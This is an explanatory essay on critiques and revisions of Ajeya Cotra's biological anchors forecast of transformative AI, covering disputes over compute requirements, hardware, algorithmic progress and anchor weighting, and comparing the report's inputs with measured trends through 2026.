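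Another commenter was surprised that respondents gave so little weight to Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, and to surveys of AI researchers. A third pointed out that Epoch AI, in its own comparison of timelines, gave more weight to Metaculus and to a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety, and less to Cotra. People who specialised in comparing forecasts therefore did not fully share the forums' confidence in Cotra.

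Two months before the October 2022 survey, Cotra had also moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, so respondents who followed her latest view disagreed with the report's date.

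## Objections to the report's inputs, and Cotra's own revision, 2021 to 2023

Cotra published her spreadsheet so that readers could try their own numbers, and between 2021 and 2023 several critics did. Unlike Yudkowsky, they accepted comparing the computation a transformative model needs with the computation a developer can afford, but they disagreed about the quantities. Most of their changes made the forecast date for transformative AI earlier. The critics who focused on hardware, or on whether the methods of 2020 would work at all, made it later or much less certain.

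### Whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the training requirement, the input Cotra had worked on longest, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He had read the report many times and listed his disagreements with it. Some barely changed the forecast date, so he argued only the one that changed it most.

In his thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. Developers have until the end of 2020 to use the extra power, with only the ideas that people really had in those years. The largest projects get about 10^35 FLOP, so the share of Cotra's distribution below that figure should equal the probability that one of them produces transformative AI.

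Besides the language-model search and the engineering simulations, he sketched three projects:

- OmegaStar is a version of AlphaStar enlarged by seven orders of magnitude, to about the size of a human brain. Developers train it on all 30,000 or so games in the Steam online store and on predicting text, images and video. The games alone use about 10^34 FLOP. The real AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses.
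- Crystal Nights repeats evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's estimate for this was 10^41 FLOP, so the designers have to be a million times more efficient than nature. They might start with large-brained land animals, make big brains cheap to feed, and reward creatures for solving puzzles, much as dog breeders get results far faster than natural selection.
- Neuromorph starts from a scan of a human brain. Developers simulate something that resembles the scan, fill in the missing details at random, and run it for a year at a cost of about 10^25 FLOP. They can afford 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains and keep adjusting the ones that work best.

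Kokotajlo thought each of the five would probably lead to something transformative within five years. Going by his own reasoning alone, he put the overall chance at 99%, but he lowered it to 90% to allow for other people's judgement and for problems he had not thought of. Cotra's best guess was equivalent to about 50%.

To estimate the effect on the date, he used a milder figure of 80%, which moves 30 percentage points of probability from above 10^35 FLOP to below it. If those points are spread in proportion to the probability already below 10^35 FLOP, every cumulative probability up to that level rises by a factor of 1.6. Cotra's model reached 30% a little after 2040. That 30% becomes 48%, so the median moves from just after 2050 to just after 2040. Kokotajlo considered this estimate conservative because it leaves an implausibly sharp drop in the distribution at exactly 10^35 FLOP. A smoother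 curve would put more probability on smaller amounts of compute.

Converting a computing requirement into a date depends on how fast computing power grows. The researcher Abram Demski pointed out in the comments that if it grew by only about two orders of magnitude a decade, as it had before the recent boom, the increase imagined in the thought experiment would take about 75 years. Kokotajlo answered that the thought experiment was only about the requirement, and that he mostly accepted Cotra's separate forecasts of prices and spending. He was confident that if six more orders of magnitude of computing power were enough with the ideas of 2020, transformative AI would arrive by 2030.

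Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a calculation about worms to object to Neuromorph, one of Kokotajlo's five projects. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. With the computation per neuron that Kokotajlo assumed, simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, for a day each, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost roughly $3. Yet Shah knew of no simulation that behaved as impressively as a worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah noted that even if they took a hundred times more computation, the cost would be only $300. He expected researchers to get gibberish until they knew how to connect the neurons and feed in signals, and to run out of computation if they searched through all the possibilities. Kokotajlo ranked Neuromorph as the least promising of the five projects but still gave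 it better than even odds.

The worm is good evidence against brain simulation but much weaker evidence about language models. Nostalgebraist's complaint about missing outcomes applies more widely. They wrote that one could replace the whole engineering example with a sentence saying that more computation would presumably help engineering simulations. Kokotajlo blamed a lack of time and space, but also said he had held back deliberately because he was uneasy about publicly arguing that particular AGI designs would succeed.

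He later became a little less sure. To his surprise, most readers who answered the post's poll had agreed with him, but he then met people who put the chance of continued improvement below 80%. He now thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that larger language models would stop improving within the next six orders of magnitude.

### The chance that no anchor is high enough

Jennifer Lin reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Biological Anchors external review*, written in April 2022, which won a prize in an EA Forum contest for criticism. She gave reasons to doubt that the network designs of the time would scale to AGI at all. She also argued that nobody knew how to define a set of possible designs that contained a working one and was small enough to search. Without such a set, developers could use as much computation as evolution did and still fail to find a working design, so the evolution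 anchor would not be an upper bound.

Part of Lin's technical argument concerned the universal approximation theorem, which Cotra had mentioned in the report. Roughly, the theorem is that a large enough neural network can represent almost any function. Lin objected that training will not necessarily find the right one. For example, a simple network that learns to add numbers of a given length does not learn to add longer ones. Theoretical work suggested that in practice such networks do something close to regression, the fitting of a formula to data, which leaves no room for working memory. But this analysis covered only feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output. When a commenter pressed her about designs with memory, Lin agreed that she had given no crisp argument against them.

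In the comments on *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, Lin's LessWrong post about the review, Kokotajlo reduced the dispute to the probability that the brain depends on some "special sauce" that nobody could find even with 10^44 FLOP. He said Lin seemed to give this about 50% and Cotra 10%, while he thought 5% was generous. Lin accepted the description and said her main point was that the rest of the calculation would hardly move someone who thought this probability was high.

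The arithmetic supports Lin. Cotra's model has no transformative AI before 2100 if every anchor is too low, so raising the probability of that case from 10% to 50% cuts the chance of transformative AI by any earlier date to five-ninths of its original value. The chance by 2050 falls from 47% to 26%, and the chance by 2100 from 78% to 43%, so the median moves beyond the end of the century. Lowering the 10% to 5%, as Kokotajlo preferred, raises the 2050 figure only to about 50%. Lin called her arguments for raising the probability that every anchor is too low preliminary, and they did not cover the designs behind the strongest models of the day.

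### Averaging anchors that contradict each other

The economist David Roodman objected to the way Cotra combined her anchors. He reviewed a draft in April 2020, and the review became public in September 2022. Roodman found it pragmatic and humble to give several frameworks some weight, but pointed out that they contradict one another. He argued that if they all measure the same quantity, a forecaster should look for the value most consistent with all of them.

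The standard way to combine independent measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability distributions and rescale the result. Cotra averaged the anchors' distributions instead. If one anchor is centred on 10^31 FLOP and another on 10^38, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the average has two peaks and a standard deviation of about four orders of magnitude. The product has a single peak at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude. Roodman admitted that it looks odd to settle on a value between the two that neither estimate favoured, but it is the least unlikely value if both estimates are informative.

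Several readers replied that the anchors represent different hypotheses rather than measurements of one thing. The short-horizon anchor applies if models can learn from quick feedback, and the long-horizon anchor applies if they cannot. At most one is right about the first transformative model, so the forecaster should give each a probability and take the weighted average. This reply seems correct for the horizon anchors but works less well for the evolution anchor, which Cotra treated partly as a cautious upper bound.

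Roodman wanted a single framework with two levels of training, not a mechanical multiplication of the distributions. At the lower level, one network learns its parameters, as an animal learns during its life. At the upper level, researchers try out designs, as evolution did, and each complete training run counts as one step. His objection affects the spread of the forecast more than its centre. In the example, the product lies close to Cotra's medium-horizon median, but it gives almost no probability to the low-compute training runs that would bring AI within ten years.

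Other critics wanted to change the weights Cotra gave the anchors. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that Cotra had dismissed the lifetime anchor for poor reasons. Byrnes started from the premise that the brain learns by a fundamentally different kind of algorithm from deep learning. If so, deep learning's data requirements don't show how much data the brain's algorithm would need, and it isn't surprising that no company had already built such a cheap model, since nobody knew the algorithm. But the date would then depend on when somebody discovers the algorithm, which Yudkowsky thought nobody could forecast.

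### Hardware

Nostalgebraist also wrote a critique of the report itself. They argued that Cotra's model was in effect a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law would continue, because with enough hardware progress developers can eventually afford even a simulation of evolution. The model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 does vary a lot with the total improvement in FLOP per dollar:

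| Improvement in FLOP per dollar | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 860-fold | 52% |
| About 8.6 million-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 78% |

A later essay on failed predictions misread these figures. It attributed the first jump to only a sixfold improvement and called the model's behaviour nonsensical. A commenter who disclosed being married to Cotra explained the mistake, and the essay's author corrected it. The model spread the computation requirement over about 20 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold gain in computation added roughly five percentage points to the probability, whatever the source of the gain. The same commenter argued that moving the figure for 2100 from 55% to 78% would not change anyone's plans much.

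The objection is strongest for claims about the whole century, such as Karnofsky's estimate of a two-thirds chance by 2100, and hardly affects forecasts for the next two decades. Cotra expected a dollar to buy about 84 times as many FLOP in 2036 as in 2020, less than the 144-fold gain attributed to conventional improvements in chips. In a passage quoted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Adam Shimi and two co-reviewers observed that most of the gain beyond that would have to come from technologies that did not yet work or that nobody could yet produce at scale. The reviewers said they had only skimmed the report.

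In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that he never entirely understood why the report's dependence on Moore's Law was an objection. He considered it one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. That comparison is too generous, because many engineers in 2020 doubted that chips would keep improving at the old rate, while few people doubted that the Earth would escape a meteor for another 50 years.

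Matthew Barnett made this second point in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). Cotra had assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years for about 50 years. Over the previous decade, it had halved only about every three and a half years. She had chosen the faster rate because the older trend had lasted much longer and survived changes in technology, and because an adviser told her that Nvidia's newest chip was a substantial improvement. Barnett thought both reasons were weak and gave about an 80% chance that her hardware forecast was too optimistic.

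Over 50 years, computation becomes a million times cheaper if its price halves every two and a half years, but only about 20,000 times cheaper if it halves every three and a half. The difference is 1.7 orders of magnitude, or around nine percentage points at five points per tenfold gain. By 2036 the difference is less than fourfold, which means a loss of about three points.

One reader thought even the slower rate might not last. The cost of a chip factory had been doubling about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows. If both trends continued from 2020, when a leading factory cost $17 billion, a single factory would cost as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Another reader replied that factories had also become more productive, so the cost of each chip had stayed fairly steady.

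Barnett's main complaint was that Cotra had used single numbers for hardware, algorithms and spending, so her final distribution reflected only her uncertainty about the training requirement. Before 2020 he had thought AI was between 10 and 100 years away, and after making these corrections he saw little reason to narrow that range. He still called the report the most useful one on the subject, partly because others could build on it.

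Kokotajlo agreed with the criticism of the single numbers but pointed out that a wider distribution has more probability at both ends, so anyone who accepted the criticism should consider transformative AI by 2030 more likely than Cotra did. He also suspected that general price trends understated progress for AI, since developers were moving to specialised chips and to less precise arithmetic, which is cheaper and good enough for training.

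### Algorithms and the size of the model

Nostalgebraist briefly mentioned a second weakness. The 34% that remains without any hardware progress comes largely from better algorithms, and Cotra had based that forecast mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model, though they did not blame her for admitting that she had spent little on this forecast.

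Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed this input and several others in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Besides a best guess, he ran a more aggressive version:

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's computation compared with the brain's | 10 times | About a third | A tenth |
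| Algorithms: requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Hardware: price halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Short-horizon anchor | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Medium-horizon anchor | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long-horizon anchor | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
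| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

Hobbhahn thought algorithms were improving faster for language models than for image classifiers. He also included what he called "software for hardware", meaning the compilers, programming libraries and specialised chips that companies were spending billions on. This may count some gains twice, because a better chip also lowers the price of a FLOP. He noted that AI had begun to improve AI, for instance by finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and that Cotra had not included this.

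He also thought Cotra had set the brain-based requirement too high. People learn from little data and cannot split their learning among many copies, so he suspected that the brain is larger than it would otherwise need to be. Cotra had adjusted the figure upward, and neither had a measurement that could show who was right.

This guess has a large effect because, in Cotra's formula, a smaller model needs less computation for each data point and also fewer data points. A model that performs 30 times less computation takes about 500 times less of it to train. If nothing else changes, a developer can afford the medium-horizon anchor's median requirement in about 2036 instead of 2044. Hobbhahn's faster algorithmic progress then brings the date forward to about 2034. Without the smaller model, faster progress would leave the date at 2044, because Cotra capped the total algorithmic gain for this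 anchor at a thousandfold, and the requirement would already have reached that limit years before anyone could afford it.

Like Barnett, Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had entered these rates as fixed numbers. He thought the results were overconfident, including those from his own version. His personal forecast had a wider range than his best-guess model and a median of about 2041, because it allowed for wars, economic crises and other factors the model left out. Although the two men shared this criticism, they moved the date in opposite directions because one worried most about hardware and the other about algorithms and model size.

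Hobbhahn revisited the post in December 2023 and withdrew his pessimism about hardware, the only one of his changes that had made the date later. He had measured chips at a higher numerical precision than AI developers normally use. His median was now 2030 or earlier, which made even his aggressive version look too conservative. He added that events had so far matched Kokotajlo's predictions more closely than his own.

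### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra had moved in the same direction by then. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She now put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

These were her overall judgements, not the output of a corrected spreadsheet. Cotra said that the 2020 figures had been close to her overall view at the time, but that she would have given noticeably different numbers on different days. Since 2020, very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and among some machine-learning researchers.

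Cotra gave three main reasons for the change: she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, she had become more willing to believe that developers could train a transformative system on short tasks, and AI had made surprisingly fast progress in some areas. She weighed these against the possibility of regulation, the enormous investment required, and the difficulty of turning a capable model into economic growth.

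The second reason could account for most of the shift on its own. Under her 2020 assumptions, expecting short horizons instead of medium ones moves the date about eight years earlier, even with no change in the assumptions about prices, budgets or algorithms.

Cotra attributed most of the change to thinking more and talking with other people, and less of it to events. The revision is therefore weak evidence that anything in those two years had refuted the report. It is better evidence of how much the report's answer depended on judgements that even Cotra found hard to keep consistent. It also left her open to the later charge that she was following the opinions of people around her.

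One commenter found it odd that the new numbers imply an almost 4% chance per year of transformative AI arriving between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% per year from 2040 to 2050. If it had not arrived by 2040, Cotra would apparently see just a 20% chance of it arriving in the following decade. The commenter, whose own median was slightly earlier than Cotra's, expected that chance to be much higher. Cotra's model can produce some decline in the yearly chance, since spending eventually reaches its cap, but it is hard to see why the drop should be so sudden.

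Another commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* thought Cotra had missed a reason for later dates. DeepMind's 2022 paper on its language model Chinchilla found that developers should increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Cotra's rule gave a brain-sized model only about two data points per parameter. If the Chinchilla ratio held at that size, the computation required would rise by roughly a factor of nine. Measured in orders of magnitude, that would cancel about a third of the reduction from Hobbhahn's smaller model.

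### AI that speeds up AI research

In the 2020 model, algorithms and hardware improve at rates that do not depend on how capable AI has become. Yudkowsky had criticised Kurzweil for a similar omission, and Hobbhahn had listed this one among his disagreements with the report. In January 2023 Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a model that included this dependence.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer's account of the work, describes a model of the whole economy that includes world output, research on AI software and chips, and the training of AI systems. In the model, software and chips improve faster as AI takes over part of the intellectual work, including research. Developers then reach the next level of capability sooner, and the more capable systems take over a larger share of the research. Rising output also leaves more money to spend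 on computation.

The most important parameter is the "FLOP gap", or how much more training computation it takes to get from AI that can do about a fifth of intellectual work to AI that can do all of it. The wider the gap, the more time partly capable systems have to speed up research before fully capable AI arrives.

The feedback changes the date less than one might expect, because it becomes strong only late in the process. Suppose effective compute has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude and normally grows by half an order a year, which would take 24 years. If AI doubles the pace for the last four orders, the first eight still take 16 years and the last four take four years instead of eight, for a total of 20.

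Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Davidson's median was 2043, compared with 2053 in the version of Cotra's model that he updated. Cotra had reached a similar median, about 2040, five months earlier. The agreement provides little independent confirmation, since Davidson worked at the same organisation and built on Cotra's framework.

Davidson had already examined the central idea in his 2021 report on explosive economic growth, several months before Yudkowsky published the critique in December, so the idea was not a response to Yudkowsky. According to the report, AI systems that can replace researchers produce more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more AI systems.

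## How the report's inputs compared with events by 2026

By December 2026, transformative AI as the report defines it had not arrived, since the world economy was still growing at about 3% a year rather than ten times that rate. It is therefore too early to check Cotra's median forecast of about 2050. But she had also forecast the cost of the largest training run in 2025, how much computation a dollar would buy, and the pace of algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI has since published estimates of all three. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox replaced the inputs of Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch AI's figures.

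The table compares Cotra's best guesses from 2020 with the record. The growth rates are multiples per year, so 1.4 means growth of 40%.

| Input | Forecast for 2025 | Record for 2025 | Forecast growth after 2025 | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion | $490 million | 1.4 | About 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | About 10^18 | 1.3 | 1.35–1.6 |
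| Length of the run | No separate forecast | Included in the cost | No separate forecast | Included in computation |
| Computation in the largest run | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 | 3.6–5 |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 3- to 6-fold | About 240-fold | 1.2–1.4 | About 3 |
| Effective compute, in 2020 terms | 1–2 × 10^27 FLOP | About 10^29 FLOP | 2.3–2.6 | 11–15 |

The 2025 record is for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose training run is the largest known to Epoch AI. The 240-fold gain assumes that algorithms improved threefold a year for five years.

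Cotra's forecast of the computation used in the largest training run was almost exactly right. She overestimated the budget by a factor of two and underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy by a factor of two and a half, so the errors nearly cancelled. But her inputs implied a level of effective compute for 2025 that was 50 to 100 times too low, because she expected much slower algorithmic progress.

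Training computation grew about fourfold a year until 2025, as Cotra expected, but she expected it to grow less than twofold a year afterwards. Most of the measured growth comes from the earlier period, so the difference between the last two columns partly reflects different expectations about future growth.

### The billion-dollar run

Cotra expected somebody to spend at least $20 million on a single training run by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion by 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports Cotra's reasons. Rose Hadshar wrote this comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments. Cotra thought that companies such as Google already had the money, and that several seemed excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little. In 2022 she became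 less confident of the $1 billion figure, after a market downturn that hit technology companies hard.

The training runs that outsiders know about cost less than Cotra's $1 billion. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, and Epoch AI's early estimate for GPT-4 was $50 million in 2022. Epoch AI later estimated Grok 4's cost at about $490 million by two methods. One method spread the price of the chips over their useful life, took the run's share, and added the cost of about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Cotra's figure was in 2020 dollars, so after inflation it was somewhat more than twice the Grok 4 estimate.

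A year later, Cotra's forecast still had not been publicly confirmed. In July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI had projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept rising at their earlier pace. Cotra's forecast also covered models that companies never release, which she guessed were two to eight times as expensive as the published ones, so the public record does not rule out that she was right.

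Companies could afford such a run by then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's was growing threefold.

Much of this money goes to things other than the largest training run. Cotra assumed that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final run. According to a reply under *Takeoff speeds update*, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 cost only $400 million. OpenAI's total is about 17 times the cost of that run, though it also includes the cost of serving customers. This helps explain how spending on AI could outgrow most expectations while the largest known run cost less than Cotra forecast.

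The two-to-ten ratio also influenced her forecast for later years. She estimated that by 2040 a leading company could raise hundreds of billions of dollars for a transformative model, which left about $100 billion for the final run. To reach that from $1 billion in 2025, spending on the final run would have to double roughly every two years. So far, there is little sign that the companies' total spending on computing is slowing to that rate.

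### Hardware prices and the length of a run

Cotra's 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar was too low mainly because she started from too low a value. By 2022, as Hadshar reports, she had raised her estimate for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18. She had based the first estimate on an Nvidia V100 chip, but its successor was two to three times as powerful. She had used public rental prices, but large companies paid a third to a half as much. She had also assumed that a chip would do useful work a third of the time, which had since risen to about half. Together, these corrections raise the figure by a factor of 6 to 14.

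The revised figure may have been too high for complete training runs. Dividing Grok 4's computation by its cost gives about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, while Hadshar's extrapolation for the best chips of 2025 was about 6 × 10^18. The lower number is the better guide because Cotra wanted to know how much training a given budget would buy.

Barnett thought Cotra's hardware forecast was probably too optimistic, but so far he has been wrong. Cotra forecast that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Crox cites growth in hardware efficiency of 35–60% a year, which halves the price every one and a half to two and a third years. However, Barnett and Cotra disagreed mostly about the decades after 2030, and six years of data are little evidence about those.

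In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander also breaks the growth in training computation into spending, price and run length. A company that owns its chips can train a larger model by using them for longer instead of buying more. Alexander notes that Cotra and Davidson ignored this, but the omission matters less for Cotra's model. Her budget is the cost of the computation in one run, which about doubles if the run uses the same chips for twice as long. Adding run length as a separate factor would count it twice.

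### Why algorithms improved faster than she assumed

Cotra assumed that the required computation would halve every two to three and a half years. A threefold gain in efficiency per year halves it every seven or eight months.

Alexander traces the error to the image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet's performance, the test Hernandez and Brown used, had become easy by 2019. Researchers had already found the simplest efficiency gains on that task, while developers of the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

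A 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* discusses, found that the computation needed for image recognition had been halving every nine months, close to the later rate for language models. Image recognition as a subject was therefore not necessarily the problem, though Cotra could not have used this study in 2020.

She also assumed a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found. Over five years, her halving times give a three- to sixfold gain, their unadjusted trend gives 13-fold, and the measured rate gives about 240-fold. Her adjustment therefore accounts for a factor of two to five in the gap between her figure and the measured one, and the Hernandez and Brown trend accounts for a factor of about 18. Hadshar reports that Kokotajlo suggested an adjustment in the opposite direction. Studies that measure the compute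 needed to match an old result miss any improvement that lets models do something entirely new.

Cotra's limit on the total gain from better algorithms matters as much as the rate. At a threefold gain per year, algorithms would reach her thousandfold limit for the medium-horizon anchor in 2026. If the limit stays in place, a developer can't afford that anchor's median requirement until 2044. Without the limit, the date is about 2032 using Cotra's original figures for spending and hardware, or about 2030 if total training computation keeps growing fivefold a year after 2025.

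### Twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and about half of Cotra's distribution for the requirement lay below 10^35. A forecaster therefore has to ask how long effective compute takes to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude. If it grows by a constant factor g each year, the answer is

years = 12 ÷ log10(g)

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year and that the measured figure was 10.7. Other sources give somewhat different rates:

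| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Crox, for Davidson's original model | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | Alexander, for the forecasts | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 | Alexander, from Epoch AI's data | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 | Crox, from Epoch AI's data | 11 | 2031 |

Alexander's figure of 3.6 for the forecasts' yearly growth factor is probably too high. Cotra's inputs together give growth of 2.3 to 2.6 times a year after 2025, and even with the faster growth she expected before then, the average up to 2042 is about 3.1. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in training computation before any gain from algorithms, so he may have used the same number twice by mistake. Correcting the figure widens the gap between forecast and actual growth.

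Even at a growth factor of 3.6 a year, the date would be 2042, ten years before the 2052 median from Cotra's model, because growth in her model slows down. With the inputs for the medium-horizon anchor, effective compute rises by nearly four orders of magnitude by 2025 and nearly eleven by 2042. By then algorithms have reached their limit, and spending has reached 1% of national output and can grow only as fast as the economy. Effective compute then grows about 36% a year, mostly because hardware gets cheaper, so each further order of magnitude takes seven and a half years. The model passes twelve orders in about 2052.

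The measured growth rates cannot continue indefinitely. Crox thought that developers could keep up the pace of the early 2020s until about 2030, after which each new generation of models would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected energy to become a serious constraint at about 10^29 FLOP per run. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level around the end of 2028. So Cotra may have been right to expect a slowdown but wrong about when it would begin.

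### Crox's date of about 2030

Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's, includes the feedback from AI to AI research. Its original version put full economic automation, meaning AI that could profitably do every task people were doing in 2020, at about 2040. Crox made two changes to the model.

He first replaced the growth rates, raising the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about twelvefold a year, which moved the date to late 2034. Crox's 2030 date also depends on a much lower estimate of how much computation full automation requires, although Alexander attributes it to the new growth rates alone.

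Crox derived that estimate from the abilities of existing models. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox put the 2024 systems at around 10^27 FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms, which gave a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of Davidson's 10^36. This change alone moves the date to 2032, and combined with his other change it gives late 2028. His headline date of about 2030 is an average of several scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035.

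The first change is based on measurements, but the 2.5% is close to a guess, and Crox admitted that it was hard to ground in data. His best evidence was that models from late 2024 did about as well as human researchers on a set of research-engineering problems when both had roughly four hours. He also warned that the result would change substantially if the true figure were 0.25% or 15%.

Evidence already counts against his most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026. In that scenario, he expected models to have nearly solved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by around the end of 2025, but the best score that year was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

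### How well anyone knows the threefold figure

Researchers can count the operations in a training run, but they must infer the gain from algorithms by comparing models that differ in many ways. Crox considered the threefold figure much less certain than the figures for computation. In his conservative scenario he halved it to 1.5, because critics thought Epoch AI's method confused savings on existing models with better performance from new, larger ones. He also thought that the training methods behind reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, might have raised the rate to ten or more.

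The date is fairly sensitive to this range of algorithmic gains. If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take about 16 years with an algorithmic gain of 1.5 a year, 12 years with a gain of 3, and 8 years with a gain of 10. Counting from 2020, even the slowest of these gives a date in the mid-2030s. A gain below threefold is therefore not enough to support a median of 2050 unless spending also slows sharply.

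The gain may also depend on the size of the model. David Schneider-Joseph, who advised Crox, gave the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It works better than older designs at the scale of current models but worse at small scales. An experiment on small models would not show this advantage, so he thought Epoch AI's figure might be too low. Other gains come from small adjustments to one family of models, and developers may lose them when they move to the next. If Epoch AI counted many of those, its figure is too high.

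Dependence on scale also creates a problem for the idea of effective compute. Suppose a new design needs half as much computation as the old one in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but only a tenth as much in a run of 10^24. A developer who moves from the smaller run to the larger gains another factor of five without any new discovery. Someone who measures progress at the frontier will credit this gain to better algorithms, though it came from spending more. Cotra, Davidson and Crox all multiplied computation by a separate algorithmic gain. If the two are linked, a slowdown in spending will also slow measured algorithmic progress, and projections beyond 2030 that hold the threefold rate fixed will be too optimistic.

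### Horizon length and METR's task lengths

Horizon length is the least tested of the report's inputs. METR, a research organisation, publishes a measurement with a similar name, the time horizon. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time.

In a comment on his blog Astral Codex Ten in early 2026, Alexander said that models could complete tasks about six hours long and that this length was doubling roughly every five months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. If either trend held for the next ten months, models would be completing tasks 24 to 34 hours long, or three to four working days, by the end of 2026.

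Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training, while METR measures what the finished model can do, so METR's numbers cannot replace the horizon in her formula. The two can differ greatly, as they did for OpenAI's Dota program. They also differ for language models, which get feedback on every word during much of their training and can then write software that would take a person hours. METR's results are some evidence that skills learned from quick feedback carry over to longer work, which must be true for Cotra's shorter horizons to be enough.

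Alexander treats the two quantities as comparable. He argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not AGI. But nobody had yet trained a model with enough computation to test that anchor. Its median requirement with 2020 methods is at least 10^31 FLOP, and about 10^32 in Epoch AI's summary, while Grok 4's effective compute was about 10^29. At the measured rates, the largest run would reach 10^32 in about 2028.

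The lifetime anchor has had a better test. Its median was 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeded that even if algorithms had improved only a hundredfold since 2020, the limit Cotra set for this anchor. Transformative AI did not follow, which is evidence against the lower half of the anchor's range, though Cotra had given the anchor a weight of only 5%.

Forecasters who use METR's measurements directly have also had difficulties. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) had used them to model when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. They could not say what task length would correspond to that point, or whether any finite length would. People also disagreed about whether task lengths would grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, which could change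 the forecast date a great deal. By August 2026 the three forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up the companies' engineers.

### Other forecasts of the time

Cotra's spending forecast looks much better when compared with those of other forecasters. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Hadshar explains that three of the questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs for the answers to be used in Cotra's model.

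| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $490 million in 2025 |
| Spending doubles every | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 9 months |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5–2.3 years |
| Required computation halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 7–8 months |

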